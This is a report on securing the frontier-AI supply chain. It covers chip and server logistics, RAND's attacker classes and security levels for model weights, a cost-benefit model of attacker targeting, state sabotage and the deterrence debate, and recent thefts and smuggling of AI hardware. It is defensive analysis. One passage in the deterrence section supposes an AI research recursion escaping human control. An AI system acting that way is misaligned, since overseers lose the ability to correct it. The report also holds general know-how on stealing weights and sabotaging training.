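# Securing the supply chain of frontier AI: chips, data centres and staff

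## What has to be protected, and from whom

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of their day. Developers train and run these models on very large numbers of specialised chips. Their supply chain is everything that goes into that work, from raw materials and chips to buildings, electricity, software, data and staff. There is no standard definition of this supply chain. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brackett (2026) warns that too broad a definition dilutes priorities, while too narrow a definition misses risks. Part of the chain is software and data, and the rest is physical. Chips travel by truck and plane, data centres stand at known addresses, and a rival can recruit, deceive or threaten the people who work in them.

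Nvidia (2026), the leading designer of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, up 117% from a year earlier. Hardware sold on this scale passes through many companies before anyone uses it.

### One server, from wafer to scrap

The processor in an AI server begins as a pattern on a silicon wafer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traces the processors of AI accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) to the 3-to-5-nanometre production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. TSMC holds the wafer, but Nvidia or another chip company owns the design. A packaging process called CoWoS then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies it with data, which comes from other manufacturers. The finished product that leaves the packaging plant is small and easy to carry.

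Electronics manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. One rack-sized Nvidia Blackwell system links 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the AI work) with 36 conventional processors. According to the *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2026, the company typically delivers racks, subsystems or modules, and its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. The goods may therefore change owners more than once before they reach a data centre.

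Much of the assembly has moved closer to the American buyers. By mid-2025 Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, was building capacity in Houston for GPU modules and boards, according to Evertiq's *Trump's first onshoring win isn’t the iPhone* (2025), which cites a Nikkei investigation. Assembly in Mexico has grown faster. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2026) puts Mexican server exports at $82.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and reports that 93.9% of the past year's exports went to the United States. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* gives a lower figure for the same half-year, a little over $60.4 billion for servers bound for American AI data centres, probably because it counts fewer kinds of goods. On either figure, a large share of the finished equipment now crosses a land border to reach the customer.

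In transit, freight forwarders, airlines, trucking firms and warehouses have custody of the server, while the seller or the buyer owns it, depending on the contract. When it arrives, technicians from the data-centre operator, the server maker or a subcontractor unpack it, connect it and update its firmware, the low-level software built into each component.

The data-centre operator holds the server while it is in operation, and is often not the company whose model runs on it. Nvidia says AI model makers use its infrastructure hosted at cloud providers. Such a developer depends on another firm's guards, technicians and locks to protect its most valuable files.

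Faulty parts go back up the supply chain for repair. A board may go to a spares room, the server maker or an outside workshop, and its replacement comes in by the same route. At the end of its life, a server goes to a reseller or a recycler. The hardware has lost most of its resale value by then, but the data on an unwiped storage drive is as useful to a spy as it was when the drive left the rack.

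### The assets

Hardware is an asset that a thief can physically remove. The computing time it provides is a separate asset, because nobody can store it. If a training cluster (the linked chips, network and storage on which a model is trained) stands idle for a week, that week of computing time is lost even if every chip survives. An intruder can also steal computing time without touching the hardware, by running his own jobs on it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of most of this field's vocabulary, cites estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years and cost $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Both models date from 2023.

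Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, singled them out because they combine all the expensive ingredients of a model: computing, data and improvements in method. Instead of paying for these again, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computers to run it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, adds that a thief can also strip out the developer's safety training. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which makes it easier for defenders to notice or block a copy in progress.

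A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved part-way through training so that the developer can resume from it after a failure. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished weights, and each checkpoint is another copy the developer has to guard.

Algorithmic insights are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, describes them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. According to the paper, stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight can be applied to every later model he builds, provided that he has the chips, data and engineers to do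 so. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model through people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned the method before its publication could have improved each generation of language models that he trained. Some of the most important insights can also be passed on in a phone call, whereas weights take up terabytes.

Staff also need protection. Researchers carry insights in their heads, administrators control access to the weights, and technicians and guards can let people into the building. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means getting information out of people, and they worried about careless talk as well as bribery. An injured or frightened engineer is also a loss, even if nothing is stolen, and RAND's highest security level includes personal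 protection for executives and those who handle sensitive material.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

An attacker may want to steal something, tamper with it unnoticed, or disrupt its operation. These aims correspond to what security specialists call breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The correspondence is exact for information, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, but looser for hardware, because stealing a truckload of servers also deprives the buyer of computing time.

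A developer training a model in a data centre has to guard against theft, tampering and disruption. An administrator could steal the model by copying last night's checkpoint and passing it to a competitor. Training would continue, and the developer might never find out. Someone could also tamper with the training data so that the model turns out worse than it should. Thiergart describes covert sabotage of this sort, with effects so gradual at first that the victim spends time and computing on a model that underperforms. Disruption requires no access to the checkpoint or the data. A fire, malicious software, or the loss of power or cooling can halt the run. RAND cites NotPetya, a malicious program that wiped computers at many organisations, at an estimated cost of more than $10 billion.

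Protection against one of these can weaken protection against another. Frequent checkpoints, kept in several places, shorten the recovery from a disruption, but RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the things that help thieves succeed. Protecting against theft can also make a disruption last longer. In its strictest set of defences, RAND puts the security of the weights firmly ahead of availability, forbidding staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. This makes sense for a developer that fears theft but could be the wrong choice for one that fears a long stoppage.

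### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), a scale that combines the attacker's people, time, money and starting position. The figures are approximate upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
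| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic effort | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | 10 experienced professionals; an insider has far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
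| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, not organisations, so the same intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND reckons that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and reserves OC5 for a handful of operations. The budgets also understate what a state can do, because an agency that has already developed its tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

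### Five security levels

RAND matches each class of attacker with a security level (SL) of the same number, a set of defences meant to stop that class. The levels are cumulative. SL1 consists of basics such as multifactor authentication and access logs, many of which come with a modern cloud service. At SL2 the organisation applies good industry practice throughout, keeps weights only on servers, and has guards at its data centres. SL3 reduces the number of people and programs with access to the weights, adds an insider-threat programme, and extends monitoring to the whole supply chain, including air conditioners. From SL4 upwards, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points and wants the limits built into specialised hardware. SL5 puts all weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use. SL3 requires two independent layers of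 defence, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

RAND is less confident about the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build one. RAND based the benchmarks largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She presented this as her own estimate, since the companies do not publish this information.

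RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside a syndicate of ten professionals because stopping either one robustly takes a comparable investment, even though a disgruntled researcher has almost no budget and may have no skill in hacking. The measures needed overlap only in part, and SL3 contains both sets. For example, when an outsider has taken over an employee's laptop, their activity on the network looks much like the employee's, so a rule that limits what one person can copy works against both.

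An organisation at SL2 has no assurance against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 addresses insiders who act with their own means, but it may not stop an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or blackmailed, because that employee is part of the service's operation, which may well be OC4 or OC5.

### Where the levels stop

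RAND's security levels address only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. The study left out integrity and availability. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the team chose to start with confidentiality because the weights embody so many costly inputs. The sequel, on insights, also deals with confidentiality. The 38 attack vectors (distinct ways in) that RAND examined in 2024 include armed break-in and military takeover, but only as means of getting at the weights.

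Because the security levels rate protection against theft of the weights, they do not by themselves measure how well a company protects its cargo or how well a building would withstand bombardment. New servers on a truck carry no weights, so their loss would not count against any level. A missile strike that destroyed an SL5 data centre would not count either, because no weights would be stolen. Some of the measures also help against other threats. Guards and searches for unauthorised devices make tampering harder, and careful sourcing of hardware protects more than the weights.

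The attacker classes carry over better to these other dangers, though not perfectly, since any operation needs people, time and money. RAND defines OC1 to OC3 largely by skill in information security. A gang with two trucks and a warehouse contact might rank low on that scale and still be better placed than ten expert hackers to steal a shipment of servers. Armed forces that already own missiles can wreck a building for far less than $1 billion.

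## Predict which target an attacker will choose

RAND's classes describe an attacker's capabilities, but a developer can't use them to predict whether the attacker will target a truck, a building, an engineer or the weights. To do that, a planner has to consider what the attacker would gain from each target, what resources the attack would take, and what the attacker would risk if discovered.

### Expected gain

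A simple model puts all of this into money:

expected gain = p × V − C − q × F

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance that someone identifies the attacker, and F is the punishment that follows. A rational attacker chooses the option with the highest result, unless every result is negative. Locks and guards lower p or raise C, good forensic work raises q, and prison sentences or sanctions raise F. Research on terrorism uses similar models. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes games in which a government chooses its defences and the terrorists then choose their attacks. Protective measures in these games either raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success.

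Planners most often get V wrong because they enter the defender's loss instead of the target's value to the attacker. A developer might value its model weights at what it paid to train them. Cargo thieves have no computers to run the weights on and would have to find a buyer who believed the files were genuine, so the weights are worth far less to them. A burnt-out transformer has no resale value, but a state that wants to delay a rival's training run might pay hundreds of millions of dollars to burn one out.

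The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, to show how the formula works.

| Attacker and target | p | V | C | q | F | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo crew, truckload of servers | 0.5 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Same crew, model weights | 0.001 | 50 | 1 | not counted | not counted | −0.95 before punishment |
| Intelligence service, recruited insider | 0.2 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 100 | 160 |
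| State striking a site, already at war | 0.5 | 500 | 5 | no added punishment | no added punishment | 245 |
| State striking the same site in peacetime | 0.5 | 500 | 5 | 0.9 | 10,000 | −8,755 |

The cargo crew has a 50% chance of stealing servers it can sell for $10 million, so its expected payoff in millions of dollars is 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.2. The weights would bring in $50 million, but the crew has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting them, so on average it would lose nearly all of the $1 million it spent trying.

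Changing one number at a time shows which defence would alter the decision. Hijacking the truck would still be barely profitable if the police identified the crew nine times out of ten. It would become unprofitable if better protection cut the chance of success from one in two to one in twenty. The intelligence service is harder to deter. Even if the developer were certain to expose it, the operation would be worth $90 million, because a punishment of $100 million is small compared with the gain from success. The developer would have to push the chance of success below 4% to make the attempt unprofitable. The recruited employee weighs the risks separately and cares a great deal about prison, so harsh penalties for insiders mostly affect the service by raising C, since it has to pay more, or threaten more, to find someone willing.

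Whether a state gains from striking a building depends almost entirely on retaliation. If F stays at $10 billion, a peacetime attack is worthwhile only if the state believes its chance of being found out is below about 2.5%. A government at peace would therefore look for methods that hide its involvement, or that would provoke a milder response than a missile if exposed. It has much less reason to hide its involvement once the two countries are fighting.

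### What the formula leaves out

A real operation usually chains several attack vectors, and the formula covers only one. If an attacker has to take over a contractor's account, use it to enter a building and then reach a particular server, and his chances of success at these steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, his overall chance is 0.1. The contractor's account has almost no value on its own, so a defender who rates each asset separately may leave it unguarded. Barnett and Wilson, two directors at the security consultancy Toro Solutions, describe how a compromised contractor account, an unexplained drone flight and reconnaissance around supporting infrastructure could look like three unrelated incidents when they are stages of the same activity. Their firm has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the arithmetic above supports this one.

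Discovery can lead to punishment, and it also ends a spy's access. When a developer finds and dismisses a recruited administrator, the intelligence service loses everything he would have supplied in later years. Covert sabotage depends even more on secrecy, because a developer that notices the damage can go back to a clean checkpoint. An attacker that needs secrecy may steal less, or use a slower and more expensive method, to improve its chance of remaining unnoticed.

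Some operations bring no immediate gain. Barnett and Wilson point out that a hostile state may want access to a data centre long before it intends to disrupt anything. The two strike rows in the table suggest why. The state would be foolish to use such access in peacetime, but it might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in a war, when it could be too late to acquire. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody is interested in a site.

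A group that wants publicity may attack in order to be identified. In that case, q × F shrinks or even becomes a benefit, and V depends on how well the public knows the target. Such a group might prefer a half-empty building with a famous company's name on the gate to an anonymous one with ten times as many chips.

Finally, an attacker acts on his own estimates of these values, which may be wrong. He may hijack a truck full of empty racks, or attack a site because of a rumour about the model inside it. A defence he doesn't know about may stop him, but it cannot deter him. The formula also assumes that he can carry out every option with a positive result. An intelligence service with few skilled teams will compare the gain per team, and may pass over a worthwhile operation because a better one needs the same people.

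### How a state could degrade a rival's AI

When a state wants to hold back a rival, V depends on how much losing a particular resource would slow the rival down. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) sets out the candidate resources. It measures a nation's AI capability by its total computing performance, which it breaks down by data centre and then by server cabinet. Running the cabinets takes accelerators, electricity and water, and training new frontier models also takes data sets and skilled staff.

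Each of these inputs follows the same cycle in the model. Growth raises demand for the input until there is a shortage, the shortage prompts investment, and new capacity arrives after a delay. If that capacity does not arrive, growth stalls. The delays differ, so a nation with plenty of accelerators may still lack the electricity or water to use them. Clancy and Naugle then add a rival with the same structure. Each nation tries to increase its own inputs and degrade the other's, through means such as physical attack, cyber operations, economic coercion, diplomacy and information campaigns. An information campaign might amplify the resentment that residents already feel towards a data centre or the power and water projects that serve it.

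The structure of Clancy and Naugle's model suggests that an attacker would gain little by destroying something the rival has in surplus. Removing the scarcest input would leave everything that depends on it idle, and the attacker would gain more the longer that input took to replace. This is an inference, because Clancy and Naugle do not calculate what each target would be worth to an attacker.

The model is a diagram of causes and effects that has not yet been simulated numerically, so it cannot rank the targets. Clancy and Naugle leave to future work which inputs a nation would choose to attack, and why. They also leave out poisoned training data and compromised accelerator supply chains, although both matter a good deal to anyone who buys chips. *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Help Net Security's summary of the paper, concludes that an adversary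 would first use mostly cyber methods, which leave less evidence of who acted. For peacetime, that fits the formula, since less evidence means a lower q. However, it does not follow from the model, and the paper's main real example, Iran's drone attacks on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, is physical.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict more specifically that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

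*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, sets out the reasoning step by step. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons fast enough to overwhelm its rivals, and might even neutralise their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on its promises to use the technology peacefully. The most likely path to such a lead is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. The recursion might also escape human control, so even an ally would have reason for alarm. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project in time, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they could. Frontier data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, most developers have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for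 months or years.

This is a claim about V in the formula. With the invented figures for a peacetime strike, the attack becomes worthwhile once the state values the destruction at more than about $18 billion. A government that expected to lose its independence because of a rival's data centre would set V far higher, and even the prospect of severe retaliation might not deter it. Delaney's review of the argument, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the possible forms of attack: cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres, or physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.

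Critics have objected to most of the steps, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer them. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could make a lead of months unassailable. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also question whether governments have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low.

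Another dispute concerns whether the threat would deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even then, because a series of escalating steps would warn the state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection that it would rather spend on research. This is more modest than claiming that the threat will prevent superintelligence from being built. It also does little to reassure data centre operators, whose sites would be sabotaged if a rival carried out its threats and the project went ahead anyway.

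Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would be too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would more likely take months or years. Rehman and colleagues fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early, while Arnold, another critic, fears that a sudden advance would catch it unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but say they come from the race for superintelligence and exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

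Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are less certain that the standoff would hold. It would require states to see what their rivals are doing, and to detect and disrupt a forbidden project faster than anyone could complete one in secret. Barnett and Scher question whether sabotage can work repeatedly, because the victim learns from each attack to close the gap that the attacker used. They also doubt that leaders would go as far as destroying data centres, and note that past sabotage has typically taken place in wartime. But of their three examples, only the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work during the Second World War clearly fits that pattern. The American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the American cyber sabotage of North Korea's took place without open war,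 and both used covert means, as the formula would predict for peacetime.

MAIM also depends, Barnett and Scher explain, on AI projects that are secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists out but weak enough for other states to observe and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore recommend that states avoid strengthening their projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic strikes alone, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A developer that blocks covert sabotage might therefore leave a determined state with only violent options.

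### When one target becomes harder

Criminologists call this displacement. After a defender protects one target, attacks move to another target, method or time. The formula shows when to expect it. Suppose that the intelligence service in the table could also attempt a remote intrusion, with an expected gain of $120 million. The developer improves its controls on staff until a recruited insider has one chance in twenty of success, which reduces the expected gain from $160 million to $10 million. The service switches to the intrusion, so its expected gain falls by only $40 million. A developer that looked only at insiders would overestimate the reduction as $150 million.

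The best-known test of whether attackers behave like this concerns terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed the quarterly numbers of transnational terrorist attacks of each type from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression to estimate how the number of attacks of each type depends on the earlier numbers of all types, which can reveal whether attackers switch between types. They combined this with intervention analysis, which tests whether a series shifts after a dated change in policy. They examined six policies. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking. Fortifying embassies reduced attempts to seize buildings and hold hostages there in the long run, but also increased assassinations. Tougher American laws in 1984 and the raid on Libya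 in 1986 had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-to-one substitution from hijackings to other complex operations, such as kidnappings. A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention methods, tighter checks were associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the checks achieved nothing overall, because noisy data can hide a real effect and four of the five studies used data from the same two decades.

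Attack counts also don't measure severity. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concludes that terrorists who bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

More recently, Hsu and Apel (2015) found a less consistent pattern in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, which re-examined the effect of metal detectors using the Global Terrorism Database and followed only groups that had already attacked aviation. Some of these groups' other types of attack increased, while others declined along with hijackings. Criminologists call such a decline a diffusion of benefits, meaning that a defence reduces crime beyond the target it protects. Data are thin across the field, and a systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada, the Canadian security ministry, found almost no high-quality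 evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

Evidence on ordinary crime is much more plentiful, and more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and redesigned spaces to make a crime harder or less rewarding. Displacement appeared in 26% of the evaluations' 574 checks for side effects, and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime moved elsewhere, on average, than was prevented.

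Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police forces, breaks down 572 of the checks by type:

| What changed | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The favourable result comes mainly from the first row. Almost half of the checks were for crime moving to a nearby place, and in those, diffusion was more common than displacement. In every other row, displacement was more common. The changes in those other rows matter most to an AI developer, whose attackers are more likely to switch from a server to an employee, or to wait a year, than to move to a nearby site.

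All of the percentages are imprecise. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence consistent with displacement or diffusion, and that many evaluations had designs too weak to support a confident answer. *When Crime Moves* adds that researchers often do not measure displacement at all, and that journals favour successful projects, so some evidence of displacement is probably never published. Offenders may also move to another jurisdiction, or to crimes that victims rarely notice or report.

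### From burglars to spies and states

Guerette and Bowers studied ordinary crime and Enders and Sandler studied terrorism, so applying their results to espionage or war means reasoning by analogy. The police guide offers a basis for the analogy by listing three factors that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with other targets and methods, and suitable opportunities nearby.

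Cargo thieves are the easiest attackers to predict, because they are ordinary criminals who want money. According to the guide, career offenders are more likely than opportunists to carry on after a setback, and are likely to choose similar targets and methods. A crew that finds server shipments too well protected will therefore probably steal another kind of valuable freight rather than take up computer hacking. This makes the developer safer but shifts the risk to the owners of other freight.

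An employee who acts alone may give up more easily than a thief. According to the guide, a casual shoplifter probably wouldn't travel to a distant supermarket because his local one had improved its security. Similarly, a researcher who copies files to his own laptop mainly because nothing prevents him may stop when something does. A colleague with a strong grievance may not give up so easily, and neither may a foreign service that has recruited an employee, since it can replace him.

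Intelligence services score high on all three counts. They work to orders over many years, they employ specialists in several professions, and RAND listed 38 ways to reach the weights. Limited time and a reluctance to learn new skills, which are among the reasons burglars give up, hardly apply to them. A planner should therefore assume more displacement than the 26% in Guerette and Bowers's review, although no study cited here gives a figure for spies. A blocked service may change its method or turn to another developer whose model is nearly as good. It may also wait, and a defender can easily mistake the delay for success.

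Enders and Sandler's results are the closer comparison because terrorist groups resemble intelligence services in their organisation and persistence. Their most suggestive finding for AI is that when governments fortified embassies, some of the violence shifted to people. A developer that spends all its security money on walls and locks may likewise expose its staff to more bribery or intimidation. The parallel is limited, because terrorists usually want attention and can choose among thousands of victims, while a spy wants secrecy and may need one particular file.

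A state that wants to slow a rival's whole AI industry can substitute almost any input in Clancy and Naugle's diagram for another as a target, so protecting the data centres may lead it to consider the power supply instead. If it only wants to stop a single training run before a certain date, it has fewer alternatives and cannot wait, so protection that delays the attack by a few months may be enough to defeat it.

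## Protect chips and servers in transit

Cargo thieves in North America stole less often in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but some of the loads they took were far more valuable. The fullest count comes from CargoNet, a theft-reporting network owned by the insurance-data company Verisk. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) reports 677 incidents in the United States and Canada in the second quarter, down 26% from the same quarter of 2025, while estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million.

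These figures cover every kind of freight, including seafood and car tyres. Thefts of metal rose from 54 to 80, and organised groups continued to target business computers and networking equipment. The average theft with a known value was worth $564,009, but a few multimillion-dollar losses pushed this up. Those large losses may also explain why the total doubled so suddenly, since Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) put first-quarter losses at $131.58 million, almost the same as a year before.

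The totals are partly estimates. In 2025 CargoNet assigned an average value to incidents where the victim gave none, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Surges 13% Year-Over-Year in Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The totals also leave out thefts that victims never report because they fear for their reputation or their insurance premiums, according to experts cited in Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft*.

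### Thefts of AI hardware

CargoNet's quarterly totals do not separate AI hardware from other freight. NBC News has reported that thieves have stolen more than $100 million of data-centre equipment in transit since June 2026. *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, a Tom's Hardware summary of the NBC report, lists servers, cables, memory, drives and routers among the stolen goods. It adds that NBC did not mention GPUs by name, although stolen AI servers probably contained some.

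Overhaul, which sells freight monitoring, has counted more than $150 million in AI cargo losses since it began tracking them, according to *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026). Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* instead attributes that figure to CargoNet and to 2026 alone. It also quotes Overhaul as finding that losses above $30 million occur weekly. That is hard to believe, because one such theft a week would total more than $390 million a quarter, which exceeds CargoNet's estimate for all freight.

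On 29 August 2026, a truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. The driver went south and made several stops of several hours each, and investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County. Press reports value the load at $11.4 million. The police have confirmed only that they are investigating a grand theft, which the victim reported on 13 September. Brink (2026) points out in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* that the police have not confirmed the value or the exact contents, named the owner or the carrier, or established whether anyone impersonated a trucking company. The police had announced no arrests or recoveries by 9 November.

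Two other reported cases involved violence. Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now advises on cargo crime, told WIRED about two trucks carrying AI hardware from Silicon Valley to Southern California, each with a private escort car. Another driver hit one escort from behind, and the other escort spun off the road after a collision that looked deliberate. Both trucks drove on and disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* says that WIRED asked five law enforcement agencies and could not confirm either incident. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) says that Pachuca had not given enough detail to identify the cases, but that two other freight security specialists had heard of the attacks.

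Pachuca also spoke to NBC about two thefts in which a car struck the escort. According to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*, one trailer held $13 million of server equipment bound for Fayetteville, Georgia, and the other held about $10 million of rack components bound for Texas. These may be the same two thefts that WIRED described, although the reported destinations differ, so adding the reports together could double-count the losses. Published accounts do not settle whether anyone has recovered the $13 million load.

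Nobody has shown publicly where the stolen loads went. Scott Cornell, who chairs the American branch of the Transported Asset Protection Association, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments of all kinds end up abroad. Freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components suggest many loads of AI hardware also went abroad. Officials suspect that China is a major destination.

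### The price gap

Stolen AI servers can escape the steep discount at which thieves usually have to sell, because American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of the legal market in China and buyers there compete for a small illegal supply. A DGX B300, an Nvidia server with eight GPUs, costs about $550,000 in the United States and sells for more than $1.1 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware. Even five-year-old A100 servers have tripled in price. An academic quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* gives almost the same two prices for a single chip, but they are much more plausible for a whole server.

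The price gap raises V in the formula for expected gain. If a buyer in China pays double, the expected gain of the cargo crew in the earlier example rises from $4.2 million to $9.2 million, before the cost of getting the servers out of the country. The crew would give up at the American price once its chance of success fell below 8%. To deter it at the Chinese price, a shipper would have to get that chance below 4%, which takes protection twice as good.

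Allowing more chip sales to China would narrow the gap but defeat the purpose of the controls. The policy has also changed more than once, so shippers cannot plan on the gap closing. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, an advanced but older chip. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped those sales, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

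### Theft and diversion

A buyer in China can also obtain chips through diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. Smugglers buy the chips, for example through a company in a third country, and then re-export them with false papers. Guards and trackers don't prevent this, because the shipment looks like any other until someone checks who the real customer is. The seller also has less reason to investigate diversion than theft, because it earns money from the sale.

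Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur International Airport show how diversion works. On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers, worth about $13 million, which the shipper had declared as computer components and planned to re-export without a permit. On 15 October they found another 30, worth about $12 million, declared as ordinary electronic goods and in transit between two Asian countries. Officials suspect a single network is behind at least five cases worth more than $25 million in total. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* considers China the most likely destination, but the authorities have not disclosed the type of chip, the countries involved or the intended recipient. The article does not suggest that the servers were stolen.

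Operation Gatekeeper, which the US Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025, exposed a US-based group that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. The Wire China observes that Trump's decision on the H200 the same day overshadowed the announcement.

The table converts the dollar figures into chips, as if every dollar had bought DGX B300 servers at the American price, so that theft can be compared with diversion. This greatly overstates the number of chips in the first three rows, because much of that cargo was other goods.

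| Goods | Reported value | Servers at $550,000 | Chips, at eight per server |
|---|---|---|---|
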